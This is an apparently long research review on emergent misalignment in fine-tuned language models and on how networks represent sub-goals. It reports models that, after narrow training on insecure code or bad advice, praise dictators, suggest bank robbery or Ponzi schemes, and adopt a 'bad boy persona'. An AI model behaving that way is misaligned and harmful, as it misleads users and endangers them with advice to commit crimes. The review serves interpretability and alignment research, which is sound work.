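Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. These answers largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed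 code as material for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the explanation can't just be that fine-tuning damages safety training.

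Flawed code and bank robbery have little in common as subjects and are related mainly because the same sort of person might be responsible for both. So if the effect does spread by similarity of meaning, the similarity is in the kind of character who would say such things rather than in the topic.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for text similar to its original training data. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 as candidates. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping its answers coherent.

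The strongest of the ten features, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those examined. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

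The researchers chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so adding them was expected to have this effect. The more informative results are that fine-tuning on several different subjects raised the same features, and that subtracting them worked in models trained on different data.

The features didn't all cause the same kinds of misbehaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while adding the sarcasm and satire feature increased errors. Models fine-tuned on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of these models. Emergent misalignment is probably not a single change from good to bad behaviour, even if one feature controls it better than the rest.

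### The explanation by shared representation

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that runs as follows:

1. During its original training, the model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, including malicious and sarcastic ones. It forms representations of these characters, or personas, and each affects what the model writes on many subjects.
2. Fine-tuning then rewards bad answers on one subject. The model could learn something specific to that subject, but making a malicious persona more active would also make those answers more likely.
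3. Training adjusts whatever reduces the error, so it strengthens the persona.
4. The persona is now more active when the model answers other questions, where it makes bad answers more likely too.

A small calculation shows how much could spread in this way. Suppose the model's tendency to give a bad answer on some subject is

tendency = a × persona + a part specific to the subject

where a measures how strongly the persona affects answers. A training step on bad code changes each part in proportion to its effect. With a step size of 0.01, the persona rises by 0.01a and the part specific to code rises by 0.01. The tendency to write bad code then goes up by 0.01a² + 0.01, and the tendency to give bad answers on every other subject goes up by 0.01a².

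If a is 3, these increases are 0.10 and 0.09, so 90% of the effect spreads to subjects that the training never mentioned. If a is 0.3, only about 8% spreads. This is the same generalisation as with the chimpanzees and gorillas, but it happens through a persona instead of the properties that apes share.

The explanation also accounts for the security course. In an ordinary conversation, flawed code is strong evidence of a careless or malicious author, but not when a student has asked for an example of a flaw. In that case, the model can produce the code without the persona becoming more active.

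Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding bad answers again made it broadly misaligned. A single score can't describe a malicious character, so the model probably already had a representation of one. Consistent with this, the model sometimes referred to itself in its written reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

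### Overlap in the data

One rival explanation is that the narrow training is broader than it looks. The training examples might resemble the test questions, or differ from ordinary data in superficial ways such as length, and a model might learn those patterns instead of a persona.

The security-course experiment counts against a simple version of this, because the code was nearly the same in both cases. A comparison by Nadaf also counts against it. Nadaf trained one model on bad data and another on the same amount of harmless data, with both sets spread over four subjects. The first model was misaligned in 26.9% of its answers and the second in 1.0%, so variety alone doesn't produce the effect.

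However, how far a trained behaviour spreads still depends heavily on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models seemed aligned in standard tests, but prompts related to coding brought the misalignment back, and models trained with more insecure code in the mixture were more misaligned. The misalignment had spread to new questions, but mainly in contexts like the training data.

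The security-course experiment has a similar complication. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained with the educational framing still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. Telling these models that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class also made them misaligned a small fraction of the time. The framing may have prevented most of the broad misalignment by tying the bad behaviour to a particular context, rather than by showing the model that the author had good intentions. Both explanations can include a persona, but in the first, the context determines when the persona becomes active.

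*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason to be more sceptical. Its experiments reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. But when the experimenters evened out a difference between the datasets without changing their meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Changes in the activations oscillated whether a model was improving or worsening, and gave little evidence of a stable internal signature.

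Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and that the same number of steps on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A shared persona would explain why training on an unrelated subject works, but a superficial difference between good and bad datasets could also produce this result, so quick recovery is weaker evidence for a persona than it seems. After longer training on health advice, the general misalignment had mostly gone, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one that had trained on secure code. This is a stronger sign of a shared persona.

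### A simpler general solution

A second rival explanation is that "behave badly" is easier to learn than "behave badly when writing code, but not otherwise", because the general rule has no exception to store. On this view, training would build the general rule from scratch, so a model might become broadly misaligned even if it had no suitable persona beforehand.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution, in which a model learns the training data equally well but stays better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. This fits the idea that training favours the general solution, although a different method might still find a narrow one.

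The persona explanation also predicts this result. In the calculation above, training relies on the persona because a small change to it has a large effect, which is one way a solution can be easy to learn. The explanations differ on whether the general representation existed before fine-tuning, so distinguishing them requires looking for it in the model before it is fine-tuned.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions alone, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted activations on training and test questions in partly the same directions. The first result is some evidence that the original model influences where misalignment appears, but it doesn't show that this happens through a persona.

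### Removing and adding the persona

Nadaf tested the persona more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning on bad data. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing them as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference between the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

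Doing this for four subjects, including code, gave four small sets of persona directions that overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. Directions for writing style overlapped even more across subjects, but about 82% of the shared persona directions lay outside the shared style directions.

Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing an equal number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Adding them to the original model caused up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random vector of the same length caused none. These results are good evidence that broad misalignment can arise through a representation the model had before fine-tuning.

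These results are less decisive about whether the effect spreads because the persona is shared. The model trained without the persona directions also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, with its score for that behaviour falling from 0.902 to 0, so it may have had nothing bad to spread to other subjects. The random directions may also have carried much less of the model's normal activity, so removing them may have been a much smaller change.

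Preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights along the persona directions had almost no effect on misalignment, which stayed at 26.6%. The toy calculation, in which training just adds to the persona, is evidently too simple. Training may change how strongly other parts of the network activate the persona, or it may produce the same behaviour through another mechanism.

In the study's smallest comparison, which is also the one most closely linked to the original discovery, Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code given an educational framing. The step without the framing raised the probability of misaligned answers more on 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. A step on harmless chat moved the model further in the misaligned direction than either. After full training, the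 educational models gave misaligned answers slightly more often than the others, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. This model may be too small to show the usual difference, but the result means that the persona experiment and the security-course experiment have not yet both succeeded in the same model.

Transfer between subjects was uneven too. Training on bad financial advice moved answers to medical questions towards misalignment by 51 units of log-probability, while training on bad medical advice moved answers to financial questions by only 11. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so overlap alone can't explain the gap. The subjects had different training data and test questions, which may account for some of the gap.

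Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering. Removing a representation and steering against it are different interventions, and success with one doesn't predict success with the other.

A better test would train the model to write insecure code without using the persona. If the model then wrote insecure code as often as before but behaved normally elsewhere, the shared persona would be the likely cause of the spread. If it still became broadly misaligned, training must be able to build a general solution without it. Researchers could also train a model from scratch on text with few malicious characters and then fine-tune it on insecure code. The broad effect should be much weaker in that model if the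 persona explanation is right, and about the same if the simplicity explanation is right.

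## What counts as an internal sub-goal and where one has been found

Premise 3 requires a network to represent its sub-goals in the same terms as its other concepts. On familiar tasks, such as fetching the key from the drawer, an agent that does this can behave just like one that acts out of habit.

Suppose one agent links situations directly to movements, so that it steps towards the drawer whenever the door is locked and its hand is empty. Another agent stores a target, such as the drawer, and has a general routine for walking to whatever target it has stored. Both agents take the same path. Only the second agent has a stored target that a researcher could change. If the researcher changed that target from the drawer to a crowbar at the other end of the corridor, the agent would walk to the crowbar.

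### Four tests for a represented sub-goal

Four tests together make a reasonable case that a network represents a sub-goal:

1. A probe can read it before the agent acts on it, and does better than a predictor that sees only the agent's current surroundings.
2. It persists until the agent achieves it, and then gives way to the next one.
3. Swapping it for another sub-goal redirects the agent to the new target, while random changes of the same size don't.
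4. It works in new combinations, such as an order or a place that the agent never met in training.

A habit could pass a careless version of any one of these tests. If the drawer is always in view, a probe can "predict" the key just by detecting the drawer. A habit also looks persistent as long as the scene that triggers it stays the same, and an edit might redirect the agent by strengthening one reflex over another. The test of new combinations is the hardest for a habit to pass. It also matters most to the argument, because a representation that works only in the sequence where the agent learned it is of little use for recognising related sub-goals.

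None of the tests shows why the agent pursues the state. To find out, researchers still have to change the circumstances, as in the open-door example.

### Sub-goals in a network that predicts actions

Some of the best evidence comes from networks that learned only to predict what another agent would do next. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) at Google trained such networks from scratch in two simulated environments. In one, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with walls had to step on coloured cells in a set order and failed if it stepped on the wrong colour. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant had the same kind of task but had to control each of its eight joints.

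The training data consisted of recordings of what expert agents observed and did, with no rewards and no labels for the colour an agent was heading for. The researchers count a single colour as a sub-goal for the ant and a fixed pair of colours as a sub-goal in the grid world, which gives four sub-goals in each environment. Every recording combined three of them.

The board alone doesn't show which sub-goal comes next, so a network has to infer it from the agent's earlier moves. In the grid world, linear probes identified the current sub-goal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle of the network onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even a perfect observer would score well below 100%, because the first steps towards different colours are often the same. The probes' confidence in the right sub-goal also rose as the agent got closer to it, as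 we would expect if the network was gathering evidence about where the agent was going.

So far, this is only a belief about another agent's aim. To find out whether the same information could direct the network's own actions, Kobayashi and colleagues added a controller between two layers. It changes the activation e by

e ← e + Ue

where U is a table of weights, with a different table for each sub-goal. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, but here the addition depends on the activation itself. Suppose the activation has four numbers, which stand for "blue is to the left", "blue is to the right", "go left" and "go right". A controller for blue could copy the first two numbers into the last two. If blue is to the left, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and the agent goes left. If blue is to the right, the same controller sends it right.

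The grid-world controllers were also low-rank, so each could read only 16 weighted sums of an activation's 256 numbers and write back along only 16 directions. That takes 8,192 weights, compared with 65,536 for an unrestricted table. The researchers froze the network and trained one controller for each sub-goal, using recordings labelled with the true sub-goals.

They then tried sequences of sub-goals that the recordings didn't contain. The new grid-world task had six sub-goals instead of three, and the ant's new task had four. In both, none of the steps from one sub-goal to the next had occurred in training. Switching on the right controllers in the right order completed these tasks with a high success rate. A controller this simple could hardly navigate around walls, so it probably just set the destination and the network handled the navigation.

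This is strong evidence that swapping works, including in new combinations. It is weaker evidence about persistence, because the researchers used the true labels to decide when to switch controllers, and it doesn't prove that the network normally controls its behaviour this way. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though probes could also read the sub-goal in later layers. The network apparently takes several layers to turn a destination into a movement, so a change near the end comes too late.

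### Finding sub-goals without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues next asked whether a second network, which they call a metacontroller, could discover the sub-goals without any labels. It works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the network's activations over a whole recording, including the part still to come, and proposes a code of eight numbers at each step. It needs the future because an agent's destination often becomes clear only later.
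2. A switch chooses a value β between 0 and 1, and combines the proposal with the code already in use: new code = β × proposal + (1 − β) × old code. If β is 0, the old code stays, and if β is 1, the proposal replaces it.
3. A decoder turns the code into a controller U, which acts on the frozen network as before.

Training rewards the metacontroller for predicting the recorded agent's next action and penalises proposals that carry a lot of information. A proposal that the switch does not use can be noise, which incurs no penalty. Sending a useful code once and keeping it therefore incurs a smaller penalty than sending a new one at every step.

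After training, the switch stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to near 1 when the recorded agent changed sub-goals. In the examples shown, it divided the recordings into sub-goals almost perfectly, although nothing in the data marked the boundaries. When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the underlying network together, the switch usually operated just once, at the start. The sub-goals therefore seem to depend on something the network had already learned from predicting actions.

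The codes were less reliable than the timing. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserted them in new layouts. Inserting a code for blue after 30 steps raised the rate at which the ant reached blue from 23% to 36%, sometimes by making it turn back from another colour. Inserting a code for a colour that never came next in training raised success from 10% to 24%. In most attempts, the ant still failed to reach the target colour. The codes came from random samples, so some may have been poor.

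### Learning by choosing sub-goals

In the new tasks, the agent received a single reward, only for completing the entire sequence. When the pretrained network chose its actions one at a time, it completed the sequence about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from.

Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a small new network to choose the metacontroller's codes, a method they call internal reinforcement learning. Each chosen code stays in force until the switch operates, while the original network handles the individual movements. If each choice took the agent to one of the four sub-goals at random, it would get six in a row right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, which is often enough to provide a usable signal.

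Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, while every alternative tested failed to learn within a million attempts. (The ant's success rate is relative to that of the expert agent, which completed about 70% of such tasks.) One alternative chose a new code at every step instead of keeping the same one. It also succeeded relatively often at first but never improved, probably because it is much harder to work out which of several hundred choices earned a reward than which of four. Persistent sub-goals were therefore useful partly because they made learning easier.

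The researchers built these tasks from sub-goals that can be combined in any order, which may not be true of sub-goals in real tasks, and they caution that the method still needs testing in larger models. The colours also have no interesting relations in meaning. A network that represents "go to blue" and "go to red" separately could pass all four tests without representing that any two sub-goals serve the same end.

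### Plans on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. A type of network called a DRC plays the game very well after learning only from rewards, without a built-in model of what its moves will do. It processes each position several times before moving. The activations in each of its three layers have the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

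In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether these activations encoded future moves. They labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if no push was coming. They labelled the agent's own steps in a similar way. Probes given only the 32 numbers for one square predicted both kinds of label far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed most of the prediction.

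Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes appeared to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a promising route that turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, an improvement that would be unlikely if the agent relied on fixed habits.

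The researchers edited the plans in levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, these edits made the agent walk the long way round in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way round in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar length did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The walking result is less decisive than it looks, because the success of random vectors varied greatly from one set to another. The box result is more convincing in the last layer, but in the first layer the edits worked in only 56.2% of cases, against 31.5% for random vectors.

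Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that researchers can read the plans without probes. They studied another DRC network and treated each of its 96 channels as a separate map of the board. In a channel for pushing right, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of planned paths and 37 that do other things.

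They also tested persistence directly, by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from recent information. The proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the researchers did the same to the other 37 channels. It still fell by 41.3% when they did this to only 37 path channels, chosen at random. The erasure should do little harm to an agent that works out each move afresh.

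When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the later push as a sub-goal in a long-term channel well before the first box crosses. It activates the matching short-term channel only after the first push is over.

The networks also form plans in conditions they weren't trained on. Bush and colleagues saw this in levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appeared partway through. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained only on ten-by-ten boards and found the weights that extend a path from one square to the next. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a level on a forty-by-forty board. A memorised set of routes couldn't have produced this result, though it was a single demonstration.

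The Sokoban networks therefore do well on all four tests. But they represent their sub-goals as directions on a map, which is one way premise 3 can fail. Suppose a box can reach a target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The two routes activate different squares on the map, and at the square where both begin, the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one. The routes can compete as ways of reaching the same target without having similar representations.

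### Planning a rhyme

Language models provide better evidence that a network can represent something it is working towards in the same way as its other concepts. In the study that included the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model's second line compared the character's hunger to "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

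When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model usually wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The earlier words in the line changed too, so that it described the hunger as a powerful habit. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

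The "green" feature is also active when the word "green" appears in ordinary text, so the model seems to use the same representation for a word it has read and a word it plans to write. This is close to what premise 3 requires, although finding a rhyming word is a much simpler aim than getting into a locked room. Premise 4 is a separate matter. For example, "rabbit" and "habit" can both complete the rhyme because they sound alike, but their meanings have almost nothing in common.

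Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for similar planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, such as "pain", and over first lines with another, such as "sick". They then added the difference between the two averages at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. Most models ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

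This result alone doesn't show planning, because the edit might only change how the first line seems to have ended, and the model could then pick a matching word when it reached the end of the second. To check, the researchers gave the model only the second line, without its final word, and asked it to supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The earlier words in the line were therefore already leading up to the rhyme, and they did so about equally well in lines written after steering.

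In one example, Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. All 23 models showed this effect, though planning was weaker in the smaller ones.

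A transformer can store a plan at one position in the text and use it later, without the plan being active at every word. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they influence the next word mainly near the end of the second. In four examples, copying the outputs of these two heads from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations.

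### Retargeting the search

If researchers can overwrite a network's sub-goals, they might also be able to overwrite its main goal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed this as a way to make AI systems safe, and called it "retargeting the search". Search here means any process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. Researchers would find the system's own concept of what people want it to pursue, find its search process, and make that concept the goal of the search.

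The proposal assumes that the system has a suitable concept and a general search process, and either assumption could be wrong. If both are right, the method would remove the risk that a system learns a goal its developers didn't intend. People would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Wentworth's reason for expecting a general search process also bears on premise 3. Solving a large problem usually involves solving smaller ones, so it is efficient to use the same process for all of them. That process would have to accept many sub-goals as inputs, much as the walking routine accepts any stored target, so a network with such a process would probably represent its sub-goals in a common format.

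A commenter on the essay objected that the part of a system that chooses sub-goals might not be separable from the rest. Suppose one part of an agent selects getting the key as a sub-goal, and a search process then works out how to reach the key. Giving the search a new target would change that one sub-goal, but the first part would keep choosing sub-goals that serve the old goal. Researchers could remove that part only if it was distinct from everything else the agent needed.

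Wentworth replied that researchers should change only the outermost use of the search, the one that pursues the main goal. The system could still set sub-goals to pursue the new main goal. The commenter agreed that a system might work like this, but still expected real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training and less on search.

Another objection is that a fast search depends on shortcuts that suit its goal. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves and relies heavily on specialised rules for judging whether a position is likely to win. Those rules would help little if its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible. In reply to a similar worry, Wentworth argued that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whatever the destination.

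The experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues give some support to both sides. A small controller could redirect the network to any of its four sub-goals, so the ability to reach a sub-goal was separable from the choice of which one to pursue. But the researchers had built the controller and added it to a frozen network. When they trained the controller and network together, the orderly switching disappeared. A system that learns to choose and act at the same time may not keep the two separate, although this result comes from only one training method.

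### An agent with redirectable reflexes

Attempts to redirect an agent's goals began with simpler cases, such as the maze-solving agent that Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied in 2023. The agent represented a feature only imperfectly related to its intended goal, and they could alter its behaviour by changing that representation. Thomas Bush, who led the first of the Sokoban studies, recounts this work in *Searching for Goals* and reports his own attempt with a more versatile agent.

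Bush's agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Players have to gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and stay alive. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so an agent trained on the game seemed likely to form sub-goals.

Bush trained probes to identify which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. They were highly accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations, because the situation often makes the best next action obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations also didn't make the agent pursue other goals. Similarly, Okcu and colleagues could read whether gpt-oss-20b had a key much more easily than they could steer its moves.

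Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each one for only one thing, such as killing cows, and penalising large changes to its weights. He then transferred only the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the copy at the new task.

Bush concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which researchers can partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that they could direct at a goal of their choice. Different goals seemed to have their own sets of weights, so a researcher could make the agent hunt cows more, but there was no single place to insert an arbitrary new goal. Even the claim about existing reflexes is uncertain, because the extra training could have created part of the cow-hunting behaviour instead of strengthening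 what was already there.

The evidence that the agent lacks internal goals is weaker still. If the observations already reveal the goal, a probe can't do much better than the baseline whether or not the network represents it. A fairer test would put the agent in situations that look identical but call for different sub-goals, depending on what happened earlier. The coloured-cell tasks did this, and probes found sub-goals there. If the same methods still found no sub-goals in the Craftax agent in such situations, but did find them in an agent known to store its targets, the case that the Craftax agent runs on reflexes alone would be much stronger.

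## Whether closeness in meaning identifies related sub-goals

A toy key is closer in meaning to a key than a crowbar is, but of the two, only the crowbar can get someone through a locked door. Under Premise 4, such cases are exceptions to a general rule that the closer two things are in meaning, the more likely they are to be useful for the same end. Testing this rule requires a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on what things are called.

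### Grouping states by where they lead

Research on reinforcement learning offers such a measure. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, describes a state by the states that an agent can expect to visit from there. Suppose the agent behaves in a fixed way, and let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The successor representation is

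M = I + γP + γ²P² + ... = (I − γP)^-1

where I is a table that counts the present state once, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less. Each row of M describes the future of one state.

Suppose a key and a crowbar both lead to an open door and then to a goal state, where the agent stays. A toy key leads to a dead end, where the agent also stays. With γ = 0.9, the rows are:

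| From | Key | Crowbar | Toy key | Open door | Goal | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Crowbar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Toy key | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The agent reaches the goal after two steps and never leaves, so the goal's entry is 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 8.1. The rows for the key and the crowbar have a cosine similarity of 66.42/67.42, or about 0.985. The key and the toy key share no future states, so the cosine similarity of their rows is 0. Judged by name, the key would be closer to the toy key than to the crowbar.

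The successor representation also has a weakness as a measure, because it puts consecutive steps on one route as close together as alternative routes to the same place. The key's row has a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the row for the open door, slightly higher than with the crowbar's. An agent should treat these relationships differently, because it doesn't need the key if it has the crowbar, but it still has to open the door after getting the key.

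The result for the toy key also depends on the dead end being permanent. If the agent instead tries the toy key, finds the door still locked, and fetches the real key, the cosine similarity between the two keys rises from 0 to 0.98, because both futures end with a long stay at the goal. Similarity also depends on the choice of γ. At γ = 0.5, the similarity between the key and the crowbar is only 0.33.

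Rewards are kept separate from these predictions. To get the value of a state, we multiply each entry in its row by the reward for the state that entry refers to, then add the results. If each step at the goal earns one point, the key has a value of 8.1 and the toy key about 6.6, so the value still reflects the time wasted on the detour. Successor features, a later version, predict features of future states instead of the states themselves. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) describes the value of an action as the dot product of its predicted features and a list of weights for the current goal. An agent can evaluate a new goal by changing the weights, without relearning where its actions lead. According to *Robust Successor Features* (2026), such methods assume that the world still works in the same way. If someone changes the lock, the agent's predictions about the key will be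 wrong, and changing the weights won't correct them.

Bisimulation groups states more strictly. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Keys to two different rooms would be equivalent if the rooms offered the same rewards and options, even if the keys' successor representations had nothing in common. But a crowbar that could also open a crate of valuables would not be equivalent to a key. Few real objects would meet this definition, and *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many methods use similarity between states instead of strict equivalence.

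Premise 4 needs a network's ordinary closeness in meaning to agree reasonably well with measures like these.

### What game-playing agents group together

An agent that learns from rewards might group situations by what it can achieve in them. Earlier researchers looked for such groups in agents that played Atari games, but the scenes in those games hardly change, so the situations in each group might only have looked alike. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) instead used Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels each time.

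An added module compressed each activation to a point on a plane, roughly preserving the distances between activations, and assigned it to the nearest of eight cluster centres. In Ninja, where the agent jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom, one cluster contained moments when the agent was about to jump to a higher ledge, and another contained moments before a jump to a ledge at the same height or lower. The backgrounds and layouts within a cluster could differ greatly.

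Fifteen people then watched clips from the clusters, each judging two of three games. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average scores were 4.10 to 4.30 for whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, and 4.16 to 4.36 for whether the clips matched a written description. These scores are high, but the raters didn't judge clips grouped at random or by appearance for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of their agreement came from the descriptions.

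Comparing pixels is more informative. The average distance between a frame and its cluster's mean image rose from 87.6 for an untrained agent to 141.5 for a trained one in Ninja, from 77.1 to 100.0 in FruitBot, and slightly in Jumper, from 104.6 to 110.3. Training therefore produced clusters of frames that looked less alike.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the clustering is inherent in agents of this kind, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They trained the module together with the agent, and the module's objective rewards tight clusters. The module also feeds the cluster number back into the agent's activations. When they plotted an ordinary agent's activations with t-SNE, they saw no clear clusters. That plot could be misleading, but it doesn't support the idea that the clusters would exist without the module.

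The clusters also separate different ways of achieving the same thing. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot in a cave, and touches from above, from the left and from the right fall into three different clusters. The outcome is the same in all three, but the movements differ. In this game at least, the clusters seem to reflect what the agent should do next more than what it will achieve.

Some clusters depended on a cue that usually accompanies the goal. When the researchers erased the carrot from a picture in Jumper, the state stayed in its cluster because the agent was relying on an on-screen radar. In Ninja, the cluster for approaching the mushroom depended on the wall at the right-hand edge of the level. In one episode, the agent saw the wall without a mushroom and moved back and forth on a ledge for a long time. Two situations can therefore be close in the network even though only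 one contains the goal.

### Successor-like structure in a language model

Language models learn from text rather than rewards, but they may still form representations of where things lead. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for them in Llama 3 70B. In temporal-difference learning, an agent predicts its future reward and corrects the prediction after each step by

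error = reward received + γ × prediction from the new state − earlier prediction

The same rule can learn the successor representation if it counts visits to states instead of rewards.

In one task, Llama chose "left" or "right" twice in each round and earned points only after the second choice. It often learned the best pair of choices from the results in its prompt. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and found a feature whose activity correlated with the error at 0.58. Switching this feature off made Llama's scores significantly worse.

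Their graph task is more relevant to sub-goals because it contains no rewards. They gave 15 places randomly chosen names, such as "grill" and "lime", and arranged them in three groups of five with a few links between groups. Llama then read 401 words generated by a random walk through the graph. Its features matched the successor representation (maximum correlation 0.62) better than they matched a table of single steps (0.49). Switching off the feature that best matched the error reduced Llama's accuracy in predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9%. Since each place has about four neighbours, even perfect knowledge of the graph would give only about 25%.

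Both correlations are the highest among many features, which inflates both rather than just one. The match also doesn't show how Llama formed the representations. Attention layers could have produced some of the grouping just by mixing information from neighbouring words, as with the words that formed a grid within a prompt. The effect of switching off the feature suggests that Llama was using something related to the error.

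Because the names were random, the words' meanings can't explain the result. "Grill" and "lime" would be close only if the walk tended to visit the same places after them. This is evidence that a language model can group things by where they lead, which supports grouping by function but not premise 4.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can treat different things as interchangeable. Its experiment used a hidden four-by-four grid in which every place had four names, and the text used one of them at random for each visit. The experimenters left out the transitions between some pairs of names for neighbouring places. After a long enough list of visits, the model predicted these transitions correctly. It had apparently learned that several unrelated words stood for the same place, and applied what it learned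 about one word to the others. If "key" and "crowbar" were two names for "a way through the door", the same ability would let the model apply what it had learned about one to the other.

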